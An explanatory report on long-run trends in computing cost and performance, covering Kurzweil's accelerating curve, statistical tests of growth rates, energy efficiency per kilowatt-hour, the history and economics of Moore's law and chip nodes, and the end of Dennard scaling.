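This curve is a double exponential, meaning that its growth rate itself grows exponentially. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023. Kurzweil forecast that around 2023, $1,000 would buy the capacity of a human brain, which he put at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He also assumed that, from 2000 on, machines would mostly do neural-network calculations, at a hundredth of the usual cost or less.

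Kurzweil was not consistent about the date. The same essay also gives "around 2020", which he repeated in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he predicted in his 2005 book that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, but the formula gives 2026.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to the book, derives the curve from a simple model. The speed a dollar buys (V) is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (W), and knowledge grows in proportion to speed times the resources spent on computing (N):

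V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂NV, so dW/dt = c₁c₂NW

The growth rate of knowledge, c₁c₂N, is therefore proportional to spending. Knowledge grows exponentially if spending is constant and double-exponentially if spending itself grows exponentially.

The model does not fit Kurzweil's own numbers. In his formula the growth rate rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or 1.2% a year, so the model requires spending to grow at the same rate. He put spending on computing at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005, which would imply nearly $300 billion a year in 1900, when the industry sold adding machines and punched-card equipment. The formula may still describe the data even though this mechanism does not explain it.

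### A statistical test of constant growth

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested whether the growth rate had been constant. They used six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had compiled in 2006: data storage per unit of volume, bandwidth, calculations per second, and each of these per dollar. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The series include a technology only if it beat every earlier one.

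Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines on a logarithmic chart. Nagy and colleagues found that the errors around those lines were not independent, because points close together in time tended to lie on the same side. They therefore allowed for correlated errors and compared four curves:

| Curve | Doubling time | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | 4 | Rejected for all six series |
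| Power function | Shrinks by a fixed amount each year | 5 | Better than the exponential on all six series |
| Double exponential | Shrinks by a fixed proportion each year | 5 | Worse than the power function on four series |
| Two exponentials joined at a bend | Changes once | 6 | Better than the power function on five series |

The power function has the form

y = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

and becomes an ordinary exponential as λ approaches zero. If λ is negative, the doubling time falls by 0.693 × |λ| years every year. With λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time of two years would reach zero after 29 years, at which point performance would be infinite. The estimate of λ was significantly negative for all six series. Since infinite performance is impossible, growth of this kind has to end, but the estimated dates were too uncertain to be useful.

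The researchers ranked the curves by the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The line with a bend scored better than the power function on every series except bandwidth, but the differences were too small to choose between the two. The study therefore provides good evidence against a constant rate, but almost none about whether the rate changed gradually or suddenly.

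Nagy and colleagues distrusted the bent line for forecasting because a trend that has changed once may change again. They also quoted Jurvetson's warning that people can tell any story they like by choosing where to divide a series. Their procedure estimated the date of the bend from the data, which answers part of that objection.

Some researchers still defend constant rates of improvement. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) argues that apparent changes in the rate come from looking at short segments of a noisy exponential, citing Nordhaus's 2007 paper in support. Nordhaus's average may be useful over a very long period, but his decade-by-decade results are evidence against a constant rate.

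### Why a curve and a bent line can both fit

Kurzweil's formula shows why the statistical comparison between a sharp break and gradual acceleration was so close. The table compares his curve with a line that has one bend, in 1958. On that line, price-performance doubles every 2.8 years before the bend and every 1.5 years after it. These values were chosen to follow Kurzweil's curve closely up to 2000.

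| Year | Kurzweil's curve (calculations per second per $1,000) | Line with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.000010 | 0.000005 |
| 1920 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| 1940 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 1960 | 32 | 21 |
| 1980 | 94,000 | 170,000 |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 2010 | 1.1 trillion | 0.12 trillion |
| 2023 | 11,000 trillion | 42 trillion |

The curve and the line stay within a factor of two of each other throughout the twentieth century. Individual machines in Nordhaus's data typically differ from the trend by a factor of three and a half, so data on a few dozen machines would not be enough to distinguish the two reliably. By 2023, however, their forecasts differ by a factor of about 260.

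The bend in this example comes more than a decade after the one in Nordhaus's series, and growth before it is fast. Nordhaus's series shows almost no growth before the war, which is harder to fit with a smooth curve. Kurzweil's formula implies a 400-fold gain in speed per dollar between 1905 and 1933. In Nordhaus's appendix, the IBM 601 of 1933 added about eight times as fast as the Burroughs Model 9 of 1905 but gave only 1.5 times as many calculations per dollar. If performance is measured by addition speed alone, the price of the machine would have had to fall by a factor of about 50 to match the formula.

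Some of the disagreement comes from what each author counted as cost. Moravec and Kurzweil divided speed by the price of the machine, while Nordhaus also included the operator's wages, which made up most of the cost of using an adding machine. Halving the price of the Burroughs Model 9 would double speed per dollar on Moravec's measure but cut Nordhaus's cost by only 9%. A forecaster interested in hardware may prefer to leave out the operator's wages, which makes pre-war progress look somewhat better.

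Koh and Magee's data suggest an intermediate rate. AI Impacts read an extended version of their series as showing a gain of 2.4 powers of ten in the 48 years before the 1940s, or a doubling every six years. Even by those figures, the change in the 1940s was large.

### Computations per kilowatt-hour

Prices are the weakest part of the early record, and measuring electricity use instead avoids them. Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation Over Time*, divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that time. This measure doesn't require estimates of what a one-off computer cost, how fast it depreciated or how to adjust for inflation. The researchers used only measured power, because the rating printed on a power supply is typically two to three times what the machine draws.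 They drew on sources including army surveys of early computers, and ran new tests on old machines. Koomey (2010), in *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, lists where they measured power, including Microsoft's computer archives and his in-laws' basement.

Across 76 machines from 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years. For personal computers from 1981 onward, the doubling time was 1.49 years. In the vacuum-tube era it was 1.35 years, but that estimate is based on ten machines and has a 95% confidence interval of 11 months to 2.4 years.

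The switch from tubes to transistors around 1960 brought a large jump in energy efficiency, because a logic circuit built from transistors used about a tenth as much power as one built from tubes. But Nordhaus found no comparable break in the cost of computing at that time.

Efficiency and price-performance are linked by a simple identity:

performance per dollar = performance per watt × watts per dollar

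Between 1985 and 1995, price-performance as Nordhaus measured it grew at a natural logarithmic rate of 0.74 a year, while energy efficiency grew at an average of about 0.46 a year over the whole personal-computer era. If both figures are right for that decade, the remaining 0.28 came from machines becoming cheaper relative to the power they drew, and the acceleration of the 1980s would be partly a change in prices and markets. However, Koomey and colleagues did not estimate efficiency growth separately for that decade, and it may have been faster than the average.

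The series starts with ENIAC, so it cannot be used to test for the break of the 1940s. A straight line fitted to the data for 1946–2009 explains 98% of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency, but this close fit hides a later slowdown. Koomey re-examined the same data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. That is a 14-fold gain per decade, compared with 83-fold at the old rate. He attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, under which smaller transistors had run faster without using more power per unit of chip area.

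Newer data confirm the slowdown. Figures from the chipmaker AMD for 2008–2016 lie almost exactly on Koomey's slower trend. *Evolution of computing energy efficiency* (Prieto, Prieto and Escobar, 2024) found that the best efficiency among supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. The data cover 9,682 entries in thirty editions of the TOP500 ranking, according to the University of Granada's *The energy efficiency of supercomputers doubles every 27 months*. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best supercomputer's efficiency rose from 4.5 to 65.39 billion operations per second per watt between late 2013 and 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. Many of the later machines use graphics processors, which are more efficient, but even these did not restore the old rate.

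Efficiency in everyday use improved faster, because manufacturers reduced the power that idle computers draw. *Efficiency's brief reprieve* (Koomey 2015) projected that it would double about every 1.5 years from 2008 to 2020. This helps a laptop that sits idle most of the day, but it does not mean that calculation itself became cheaper at that rate.

### What happened after 2005

A smoothly accelerating curve implies that doubling times keep shrinking after 2005, while a line with one bend implies that they stay the same. Both forecasts were wrong, and the accelerating curve's was further off.

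AI Impacts found that between about 2011 and 2017, the price-performance of the cheapest hardware, measured by peak FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, improved at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years. At that rate, it doubles every three to five years and grows 2.4 to 4 times in six years. Kurzweil's curve implies a gain of 60 times over the same six years, and the line in the table implies 15 times.

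The failure of Kurzweil's curve took some time to show, and a forecaster who checked it in 2010 could reasonably have thought it was accurate. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended Koh and Magee's price-performance series to 2014 and found a gain of 3.5 powers of ten since 2000, only slightly less than the 3.8 that Kurzweil's curve implies. AI Impacts noted that the data seemed to decline sharply in the last few years and to include only ordinary processors.

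Graphics processors at first make the comparison more favourable to Kurzweil. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* (2009) put them at a couple of trillion FLOP/s for roughly $500, or 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s for $1,000. If one floating-point operation counts as one calculation, their price-performance was almost seven times what his curve gives for that year. To be on the curve in 2023, it would have had to double every 15 months from 2009.

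At the rates AI Impacts measured, $1,000 would have bought 30 to 100 trillion FLOP/s by 2023, at least 100 times less than the curve implies. Even if price-performance had doubled every two years from 2009, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's datacenter chips on 16-bit numbers, $1,000 would have bought 20 times less than the curve implies. The bent line gives 42 trillion, which is within the 30 to 100 trillion range, but largely by luck. Graphics processors were about 50 times above that line in 2009, and their slower growth afterward brought them back near it.

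Moravec's forecast was more accurate. His 100 million MIPS equals 100 trillion instructions per second. On the same rough conversion, hardware reaches that level between 2023 and 2031 at the slower rates, and in 2018 with a two-year doubling time. His estimate of the hardware date was reasonable, even though he saw a hint in his chart that the doubling time would shorten further, and it did not.

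The bent line still fits the data only if another bend is added, this time downward. Nagy and colleagues had worried about this problem. With enough bends, a line can fit almost any history, but adding them does not help a forecaster predict when the next one will come.

### How much the series share

These studies are less independent than their number suggests, because many of them reuse the same machines and performance estimates.

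| Series | Main source of early performance data | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | His own list | Price per machine |
| Kurzweil | Several sources, including Moravec's list | A selection of 49 machines |
| Nagy and colleagues | Koh and Magee, who drew largely on Moravec for computing | Tests of different curves |
| Nordhaus | Moravec, Knight and others | Operators' wages and later benchmarks |
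| Koomey and colleagues | Nordhaus | Measured electricity use |

Kurzweil's historical chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, lists Moravec's data file and 1988 book among its sources. Koomey took his performance figures from Nordhaus or scaled figures for newer machines to match them, so an error in Nordhaus's estimate of a 1955 computer's speed would distort both the cost and efficiency figures. Only the electricity measurements provide a separate check.

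The evidence for slower growth after 2000 is stronger in this respect, since the AMD figures and the supercomputer rankings do not depend on Moravec's list. For the years before 1945, the charts rely so heavily on that list that their agreement adds little evidence. Their disagreement is more informative, because it shows how much the results depend on which machines the researchers kept and whether they counted the operator's wages. Using largely the same machines, Kurzweil finds a doubling time of about three years, the extended Koh and Magee series gives six, and Nordhaus finds no clear growth.

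## Transistor counts, Moore's 1975 revision and the pace of chip generations

Transistor counts are a record of progress since 1959 that does not depend on Moravec's list or the wages of calculator operators. The number of components on the most complex chips doubled about every year until the mid-1970s and about every two years after that. Chipmakers introduced a new technology node, or manufacturing generation, roughly every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years until 2014, when the pace slowed again. None of these changes coincides with the mid-1980s acceleration that Nordhaus found.

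### Moore's forecast of 1965

Gordon Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, one of the first companies to make integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that these chips would become the cheapest way to build electronics. But the first chips had cost significantly more than the same parts wired together by hand, and their only real customers were NASA and the American military, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

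Moore forecast the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. At first, adding components makes each one cheaper, because a chip and its package cost about the same however many components they hold. Beyond some number, the growing risk that a defect ruins the whole chip outweighs this saving. In the following invented example, every chip costs $1 to make, and the share of chips that work is e^(−n/50), where n is the number of components.

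| Components per chip | Share of chips that work | Cost per working component |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 12 cents |
| 50 | 37% | 5.4 cents |
| 100 | 14% | 7.4 cents |
| 200 | 2% | 27 cents |

The cheapest design has 50 components. If engineers halve the defect rate, it has 100, and each component costs 2.7 cents.

In 1965, Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest on chips with 50 components. He expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much to make. A chip with the lowest cost per component would then have 20 times as many components and cost twice as much.

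Moore based his longer-term forecast on a line through five data points, starting with a single transistor from 1959. The line showed a doubling every year. Sixteen doublings from one component give 65,536, so he forecast 65,000 components by 1975. He later told an interviewer that he'd had no real feeling for how precise the forecast was.

The forecast was nearly right. In 1975 Intel, which Moore had co-founded in 1968, was preparing a memory chip with about 32,000 components, one doubling short of the target. But Moore's 1975 graph shows the component counts of complex chips, whereas the forecast was for the count at minimum cost.

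### How Moore arrived at two years

Yearly doubling from 1959 to 1975 amounts to a 65,000-fold increase. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) estimated how much of this growth came from larger chips and how much from finer lines, and attributed the rest to what he called circuit and device cleverness. The last two columns below restate his factors.

| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Natural logarithmic rate per year |
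|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 0.187 |
| Finer lines and spaces | 32 | 5.0 | 0.217 |
| Cleverness | 100 | 6.7 | 0.289 |
| Total | 65,000 | 16.0 | 0.693 |

Early chips used much of their surface for wiring and insulation between components. Designers gradually filled this space with components and made each one as small as the manufacturing process allowed. This cleverness contributed more than either of the other sources, but Moore calculated its contribution as a remainder, so the figure also includes any errors in his estimates of the other two.

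He then considered how long each source would last. He saw no fundamental obstacle to reducing the defects that limited chip size. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, and he expected no basic problems until they reached about one micrometre. Finer lines could therefore still produce at least as large a gain as they already had.

Moore concluded that cleverness, by contrast, could raise density by only another factor of four, because Intel's new memory chip had almost no wasted space left to remove. The chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), passed packets of electric charge along a row of electrodes and needed no contacts between its memory cells.

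His figures also explain the timing. At its old rate of 0.289 a year, cleverness would use up a factor of four in

ln 4 / 0.289 = 4.8 years

or by about 1980. Larger chips and finer lines would then continue at a combined 0.404 a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Moore wrote that the new slope "might approximate a doubling every two years" by the end of the decade, which is a little more cautious than his own numbers.

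Moore based his 1975 forecast on causes, and it departed sharply from the earlier trend. Continuing that trend would have given a thousandfold increase in ten years, compared with 32-fold at the new rate.

Moore predicted the new rate correctly, but growth slowed almost immediately, sooner than he expected. The CCD memory made too many errors, partly because natural background radiation disturbed the stored charge, and Intel gave up on it. If yearly doubling had lasted until 1980, chips that year would have had almost six times as many components as they did with doubling every two years from 1975.

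Moore also underestimated how much further cleverness in design could shrink circuits. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2020) reports that better circuit design shrank the smallest memory cell by 62%, a factor of 2.6, between 1995 and 2004.

Even so, the two-year rate held for decades. *Moore's Law@50* (Laws, 2015) reports that an Intel Pentium processor had nearly five million transistors in 1995 and that Intel and AMD processors had more than a billion in 2010. That is about 7.6 doublings in 15 years, or one every two years. This slower growth began at about the same time as Nordhaus's slowest decade, although progress in IBM's large computers had slowed ten years earlier.

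### Where "18 months" came from

Many accounts of Moore's law, including Nordhaus's, give a doubling time of 18 months. Moore rejected the figure in a 1997 interview, Scientific American's *Gordon E. Moore*, saying "I never said 18 months". He attributed the figure to David House, an Intel executive, in a later conference speech that eWeek reported. Moore never formally agreed to House's version, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Moore's Law*.

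Flamm, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, traces the figure to memory chips. From the mid-1970s, manufacturers introduced a new generation of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, about every three years. Each generation stored four times as many bits as the last, so capacity doubled twice in that time.

The 18-month version is therefore about right for memory and too fast for processors. Memory chips have a simpler design, and they also grew in area. The number of transistors per square millimetre of DRAM doubled only about every 26 months between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. Over ten years, a quantity grows 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months and 32-fold if it doubles every two years, so using the wrong version makes a ten-year forecast wrong by a factor of about three.

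### From transistor counts to cost per transistor

Price-performance depends on what transistors cost as well as on how many fit on a chip. Flamm connects the two with an identity:

cost per transistor = (processing cost / area of good silicon) × (silicon area / transistor)

A factory makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer, and good silicon is the part of the wafer that ends up in working chips. The formula does not include the number of transistors per chip. If a new chip is twice as large and has twice as many transistors, each transistor costs the same as before.

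Each new node traditionally made the smallest printable feature 30% smaller, which cut the area of a transistor by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). If the processing cost per unit area stays the same, the cost of a transistor also roughly halves, and the yearly fall in that cost depends only on how often a new node arrives.

| Time between nodes | Calculation | Yearly fall in cost per transistor | Gain over 12 years |
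|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 − 0.5^(1/3) | 21% | 16 times |
| 2 years | 1 − 0.5^(1/2) | 29% | 64 times |

For decades, the processing cost per area of silicon stayed nearly constant. IEEE Spectrum gives several reasons. The yield, or share of chips that work, rose from around 20% in the 1970s to 80–90% in 2015. Larger wafers made many steps cheaper per chip. The machines that print patterns on silicon became 100 times as expensive over 35 years but 100 times as fast.

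Not all of these gains could continue. Raising the yield from 20% to 85% cuts the cost of good silicon by a factor of more than four, but going from 85% to 100% would cut it by only another 15%. Chipmakers therefore came to depend more on faster machines and larger wafers.

The identity covers only manufacturing. Memory prices fell by well over 40% a year between 1974 and 1985, about twice as fast as three-year nodes would imply. Flamm attributes the difference partly to better circuit designs and more layers of wiring, which let engineers pack components more tightly.

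### The change to two-year nodes

According to Flamm, the interval between technology nodes shortened from three years to two in the mid-1990s. Industry documents first dated the change to 1995 and later to 1998.

He attributes much of the speed-up to planning. A new node requires new printing machines, materials, factory equipment and design software from different companies, and a delay in any of them can hold up the rest. In the early 1990s SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, sponsored a roadmap that set out what each supplier had to have ready and when. SEMATECH wanted new nodes to arrive sooner so that American companies could compete better with foreign ones. The plan grew into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, and nodes arrived every two years for over a decade.

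The timing fits this explanation, but we can't know how fast the industry would have moved without a roadmap. Flamm also consulted for SEMATECH, though not until the 2000s. Part of the speed-up at Intel was catching up. Its manufacturing fell behind after it left the memory business in 1985, and in 1991 it adopted a node three years after the memory makers had. It then introduced a new node every two years while the rest of the industry still took three, and caught up in 1997.

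In 2015 Intel gave its investors a version of the cost identity, with every figure set to 1 at the 130-nanometre (nm) node.

| Year | Node | Processing cost per area | Area per transistor | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 130 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2004 | 90 nm | 1.09 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| 2006 | 65 nm | 1.24 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 45 nm | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 2010 | 32 nm | 1.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
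| 2012 | 22 nm | 1.93 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2014 | 14 nm | 2.49 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Nodes arrived exactly on schedule, but the cost of a transistor fell by an average of only 17% a year, less than the 21% that three-year nodes would have produced under the old conditions. Until 2012, area per transistor shrank by 38% per node instead of 50%, mainly because the wiring in processors became more complex. Processing also became more expensive.

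Flamm found it puzzling that the area shrank by exactly the same percentage five times in a row, and he suspected that Intel had used a long-run trend instead of measurements. The overall rate is still plausible. IEEE Spectrum reports that over roughly the same period, the industry's cost per area rose by about 10% a year while area per transistor fell by about 25%, which implies that cost per transistor fell by about 17.5% a year (1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825).

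One reason for the rising cost was that wafers stopped getting larger. Each earlier increase in wafer size had sharply reduced the processing cost per area. The last increase, to a diameter of 300 millimetres, came around 2002. In 2005 Intel expected to move to 450-millimetre wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, at the 22 nm node, but it still used 300-millimetre wafers when it introduced 22 nm in 2012. If the processing cost per area had stayed at its 2002 level, a transistor in 2014 would have cost 60% less than it did.

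### The slowdown after 2014

Intel repeatedly delayed its 10 nm node, the successor to 14 nm. Flamm put its arrival in late 2019 at the earliest, five years after 14 nm. Companies that design chips but pay others to make them had run into trouble sooner. NVIDIA and AMD skipped the 20 nm generation for their graphics processors, going from 28 nm in 2011 to 14 and 16 nm in 2016.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design, moved ahead of Intel in these years. The two companies' node names are not directly comparable, because names no longer correspond to a particular feature size. Flamm notes that people in the industry considered TSMC's 10 nm process only about half a generation ahead of Intel's 14 nm.

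TSMC started volume production of its 2 nm node in the last quarter of 2025, according to TechSpot, three years after its 3 nm node. Zhang (2026), covering the company's October 2026 earnings call in *台积电法说会*, reports that the next node, A14, is due to enter volume production in 2028. TSMC, the leading manufacturer, has therefore returned to roughly the pace of the 1980s.

Each new node also increases transistor density much less than it did then. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* reports that density rises 15% from 3 nm to 2 nm, whereas a new node traditionally doubled it. At 15% every three years, density would take about 15 years to double. The 2 nm node has other advantages, including higher speed and lower power use.

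Whether 2 nm transistors are cheaper depends on the price of a wafer, which TSMC does not publish. TechNode (2025) cited a Taiwanese report of $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer and up to $45,000 for the generation after it. A 3 nm wafer cost around $20,000, so the 2 nm price would be about 50% higher. But TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) cites a report of a much smaller increase. Dividing the ratio of the 2 nm wafer price to the 3 nm price by 1.15, for the 15% gain in density, gives the ratio of their prices per transistor.

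| 2 nm wafer compared with 3 nm | Price per transistor |
|---|---|
| 10% more expensive | 4% lower |
| 20% more expensive | 4% higher |
| 50% more expensive | 30% higher |

This calculation ignores differences in yield, but even the most favourable report implies a fall of 4% in three years, compared with 50% under the old pattern.

PhoneArena wrote that, if the 50% increase were correct, this would be the first major node change to raise the wafer cost per transistor, but earlier evidence suggests otherwise. Many chip designers complained that their cost per transistor had risen at 20 nm, and Samsung's director of foundry marketing acknowledged an increase at 14 nm. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims mentions an analysis that found no decrease in more than a decade. Intel's own figures show its costs still falling in 2014, so the decline probably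 ended at different times for different companies.

Wafer prices also include profit. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, so on average a wafer that sells for $20,000 costs the company less than $7,000 to make. More competition could therefore make transistors cheaper without any technical progress. The margin was lower than in the previous quarter, which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to larger shipments of 2 nm chips. The new node is apparently less profitable than older ones, at least at first, so its high prices reflect higher costs as well as TSMC's strong market position.

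### How far the industry made the law come true

Moore's law owes part of its reputation for accuracy to changes in its definition. In 1965 it referred to the number of components per chip that minimized the cost per component, and in 1975 to the number on the most complex chips. By the early 1980s people applied it mainly to memory, and in 1995 Moore used both memory chips and processors. Some popular versions refer to speed instead.

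The choice of data also made the trend look smoother. Moore's 1975 graph shows no chips from 1965 to 1968, and he later explained that it had been hard to find products close to the potential limit in those years. Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles in 1977 without making clear that it covered only the most complex chips. Moore also had inside information. His last data point in 1965 was a chip that Fairchild had not yet released, and his 1975 argument relied on an unreleased Intel product.

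Companies also worked to keep the law true. In the 1997 interview, Moore called it in one respect a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive. He thought it had helped Japanese companies in particular, because they could see from it where the industry was heading. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore designed it as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. He and his associates promoted it throughout the industry because Intel depended on other companies to develop the necessary materials and equipment.

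Competition kept chip generations on schedule, as the 64-kilobit memory chip shows. Most American manufacturers tried ambitious new techniques for it and ran into delays, which in earlier years would probably have held up the whole generation. But Japanese companies improved their existing designs instead, reached the market almost two years earlier and took most of it.

Redefinition cannot explain everything, though. Processor transistor counts doubled every two years from 1995 to 2010, and memory density grew steadily for almost two decades, whichever version of the law one prefers. Companies also cannot meet a target just by agreeing on it. Intel had built the two-year cycle into its marketing as "tick-tock" and had strong commercial reasons to continue, but the 10 nm node still came years late. The larger wafers were also part of the plan.

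The law is best understood as a schedule that companies could keep while it was technically possible and customers paid for it. This became steadily harder. Moore said in 1997 that advances his colleagues had once made relatively casually now took teams of PhDs, and that Intel would spend about $2.5 billion on research and development that year. Flamm dates the last edition of the official roadmap, which was incomplete, to 2012 and reports that Intel and others withdrew from the roadmap around then. Their withdrawal may have contributed to the slowdown, but they may equally have left because the schedule was becoming impossible to keep.

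### Why more transistors need not mean cheaper or faster computing

Performance can improve without more transistors, so transistor counts alone can understate gains in speed. Intel's 486 processor ran 20 million instructions per second in 1989, and improved versions with the same number of transistors ran 27 million in 1990 and 41 million in 1991.

Manufacturers can also make transistors cheaper without putting more of them on each chip. By 2015 they could economically fit more than ten billion transistors on a processor, but few chips had nearly that many. For most products, companies used smaller transistors to make smaller and cheaper chips.

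Design costs can cancel out the savings from cheaper transistors. Flamm cites an estimate that designing an advanced chip cost under $30 million at the 90 nm node in 2004 and $270 million at 16 and 14 nm in 2014. A $270 million design adds $2.70 to the cost of each chip if 100 million are made, but $270 if only one million are. The same node can therefore make computing cheaper for a phone manufacturer and more expensive for a company with a specialised product.

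The timing of the rate changes is further evidence that cheaper transistors explain only part of the fall in the cost of computing. Nordhaus's series accelerates in 1985, when new nodes still arrived every three years. If the cost of a transistor halves every three years, it falls at a natural logarithmic rate of 23% a year, less than a third of the 74% he found for the following decade. When new nodes began arriving more often in the mid-1990s, the cost of computing did not fall any faster, and its decline may even have slowed slightly. Most of the improvement in those decades must have come from other sources, such as higher clock rates, better processor designs and the spread of cheap personal computers.

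## Single-thread speed and the end of Dennard scaling

Until about 2004, smaller transistors were also faster, and chipmakers raised clock rates with every generation. They stopped because, once they could no longer lower the voltage, faster chips would have produced too much heat. Single-core speed had been growing by roughly 50% a year. Growth then fell to about 20% a year, and it has been about 10% since the mid-2010s.

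### Why smaller transistors were faster

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage together. A voltage on a transistor's gate, an electrode that sits on a thin layer of insulation, lets current flow through the silicon underneath. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a blog post by Derek Jones, gives the current as

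I ∝ W × V² / (L × t)

where W and L are the transistor's width and length, t is the thickness of the insulation and V is the voltage. If engineers divide all four by k, the current also falls by k. So does the capacitance C, the charge the gate stores per volt, which is proportional to W × L / t. The time a transistor takes to switch is the charge it needs divided by the current:

delay ∝ C × V / I, which changes by (1/k × 1/k) / (1/k) = 1/k

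The clock frequency f can therefore rise by k. Transistors use power mainly when they switch, so

power per transistor ∝ C × V² × f, which changes by 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k²

Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip, and power per unit of area stays the same. In a traditional chip generation, k is about 1.4, so the clock runs 40% faster, each transistor uses half as much power, and the chip holds twice as many transistors.

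Dennard scaling depends on lowering the voltage, because power rises with the square of the voltage. The table shows the change over one generation with and without a drop in voltage.

| | Voltage falls by k, frequency rises by k | Voltage fixed, frequency rises by k | Voltage and frequency fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 1/k | 1/k | 1/k |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 1 | 1/k |
| Transistors per area | k² | k² | k² |
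| Power per area | 1 | k² | k |
| Power per area at k = 1.4 | unchanged | doubles | rises 40% |

Five generations of rising clock rates at a fixed voltage would produce 32 times as much heat from the same chip area. Even at a constant clock rate, heat would rise by 40% per generation if all the transistors were in use.

The industry followed Dennard's rule only loosely. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, report that processors ran at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, through four generations. Chipmakers could hold the voltage constant because they had switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power. From then on they lowered the voltage in step with transistor size, but clock frequency doubled with each generation instead of rising by 40%, as designers found further ways to speed up the clock. As a result,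 power per unit of area rose 30-fold between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s, and chips were already hot by the time the voltage stopped falling.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor switches on when the voltage on its gate exceeds its threshold voltage. To lower the supply voltage without losing speed, engineers have to lower the threshold too. But a transistor that is off still leaks a little current, and the leakage rises exponentially as the threshold falls. This happens because some electrons always have enough thermal energy to cross the barrier that should stop them, an effect that depends on temperature rather than the size of the transistor.

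Horowitz and colleagues give an example in which raising the threshold by about 0.16 volts cuts leakage 100-fold, or tenfold for every 0.08 volts. At that rate, reducing a threshold of 0.30 volts by 30%, as Dennard's rule requires, increases the leakage of each transistor by a factor of

10^(0.09 / 0.08) = 13

Dennard had noted the problem in his original paper, but leakage was then too small to matter much. By the early 2000s it was a substantial part of a chip's power use. Engineers could still lower the supply voltage without lowering the threshold, but that made the transistors slower.

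The insulation under the gate was also reaching its limit because, according to Shape of Code, it leaks significantly once it is less than seven atoms thick. Manufacturers replaced the material around 2007, which let them keep shrinking transistors but did not bring back the old reductions in voltage. The annual decline in the energy a transistor uses to switch slowed from about 41% to 20%.

The end of Dennard scaling has no exact date. Horowitz and colleagues place the voltage slowdown at the 130 nm node, which Intel introduced in 2002, and earlier for the fastest processors. *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (Esmaeilzadeh, Blem and colleagues, 2013) puts the end at 90 nm, which Intel reached in 2004, and Shape of Code dates it to 2007.

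Clock rates stalled around 2003–2004, and in 2004 Intel cancelled its development of faster single-core processors. Higher frequencies were still physically possible. *45-year CPU evolution* (2018) reports that a water-cooled IBM mainframe processor ran at 5.2 gigahertz in 2017, when nearly all others ran at 3 to 4. But the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) concluded that the extra power needed for higher frequencies made them economically questionable.

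### Four measurements of the slowdown

Most studies of processor speed use the SPEC CPU benchmarks, which also supplied Nordhaus's scores for the newest machines. The integer tests include tasks such as compiling code and compressing video, and the floating-point tests are mostly scientific calculations. SPEC published six versions between 1989 and 2017. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, so researchers link two versions through machines that have run both, much as Nordhaus did with his older measures.

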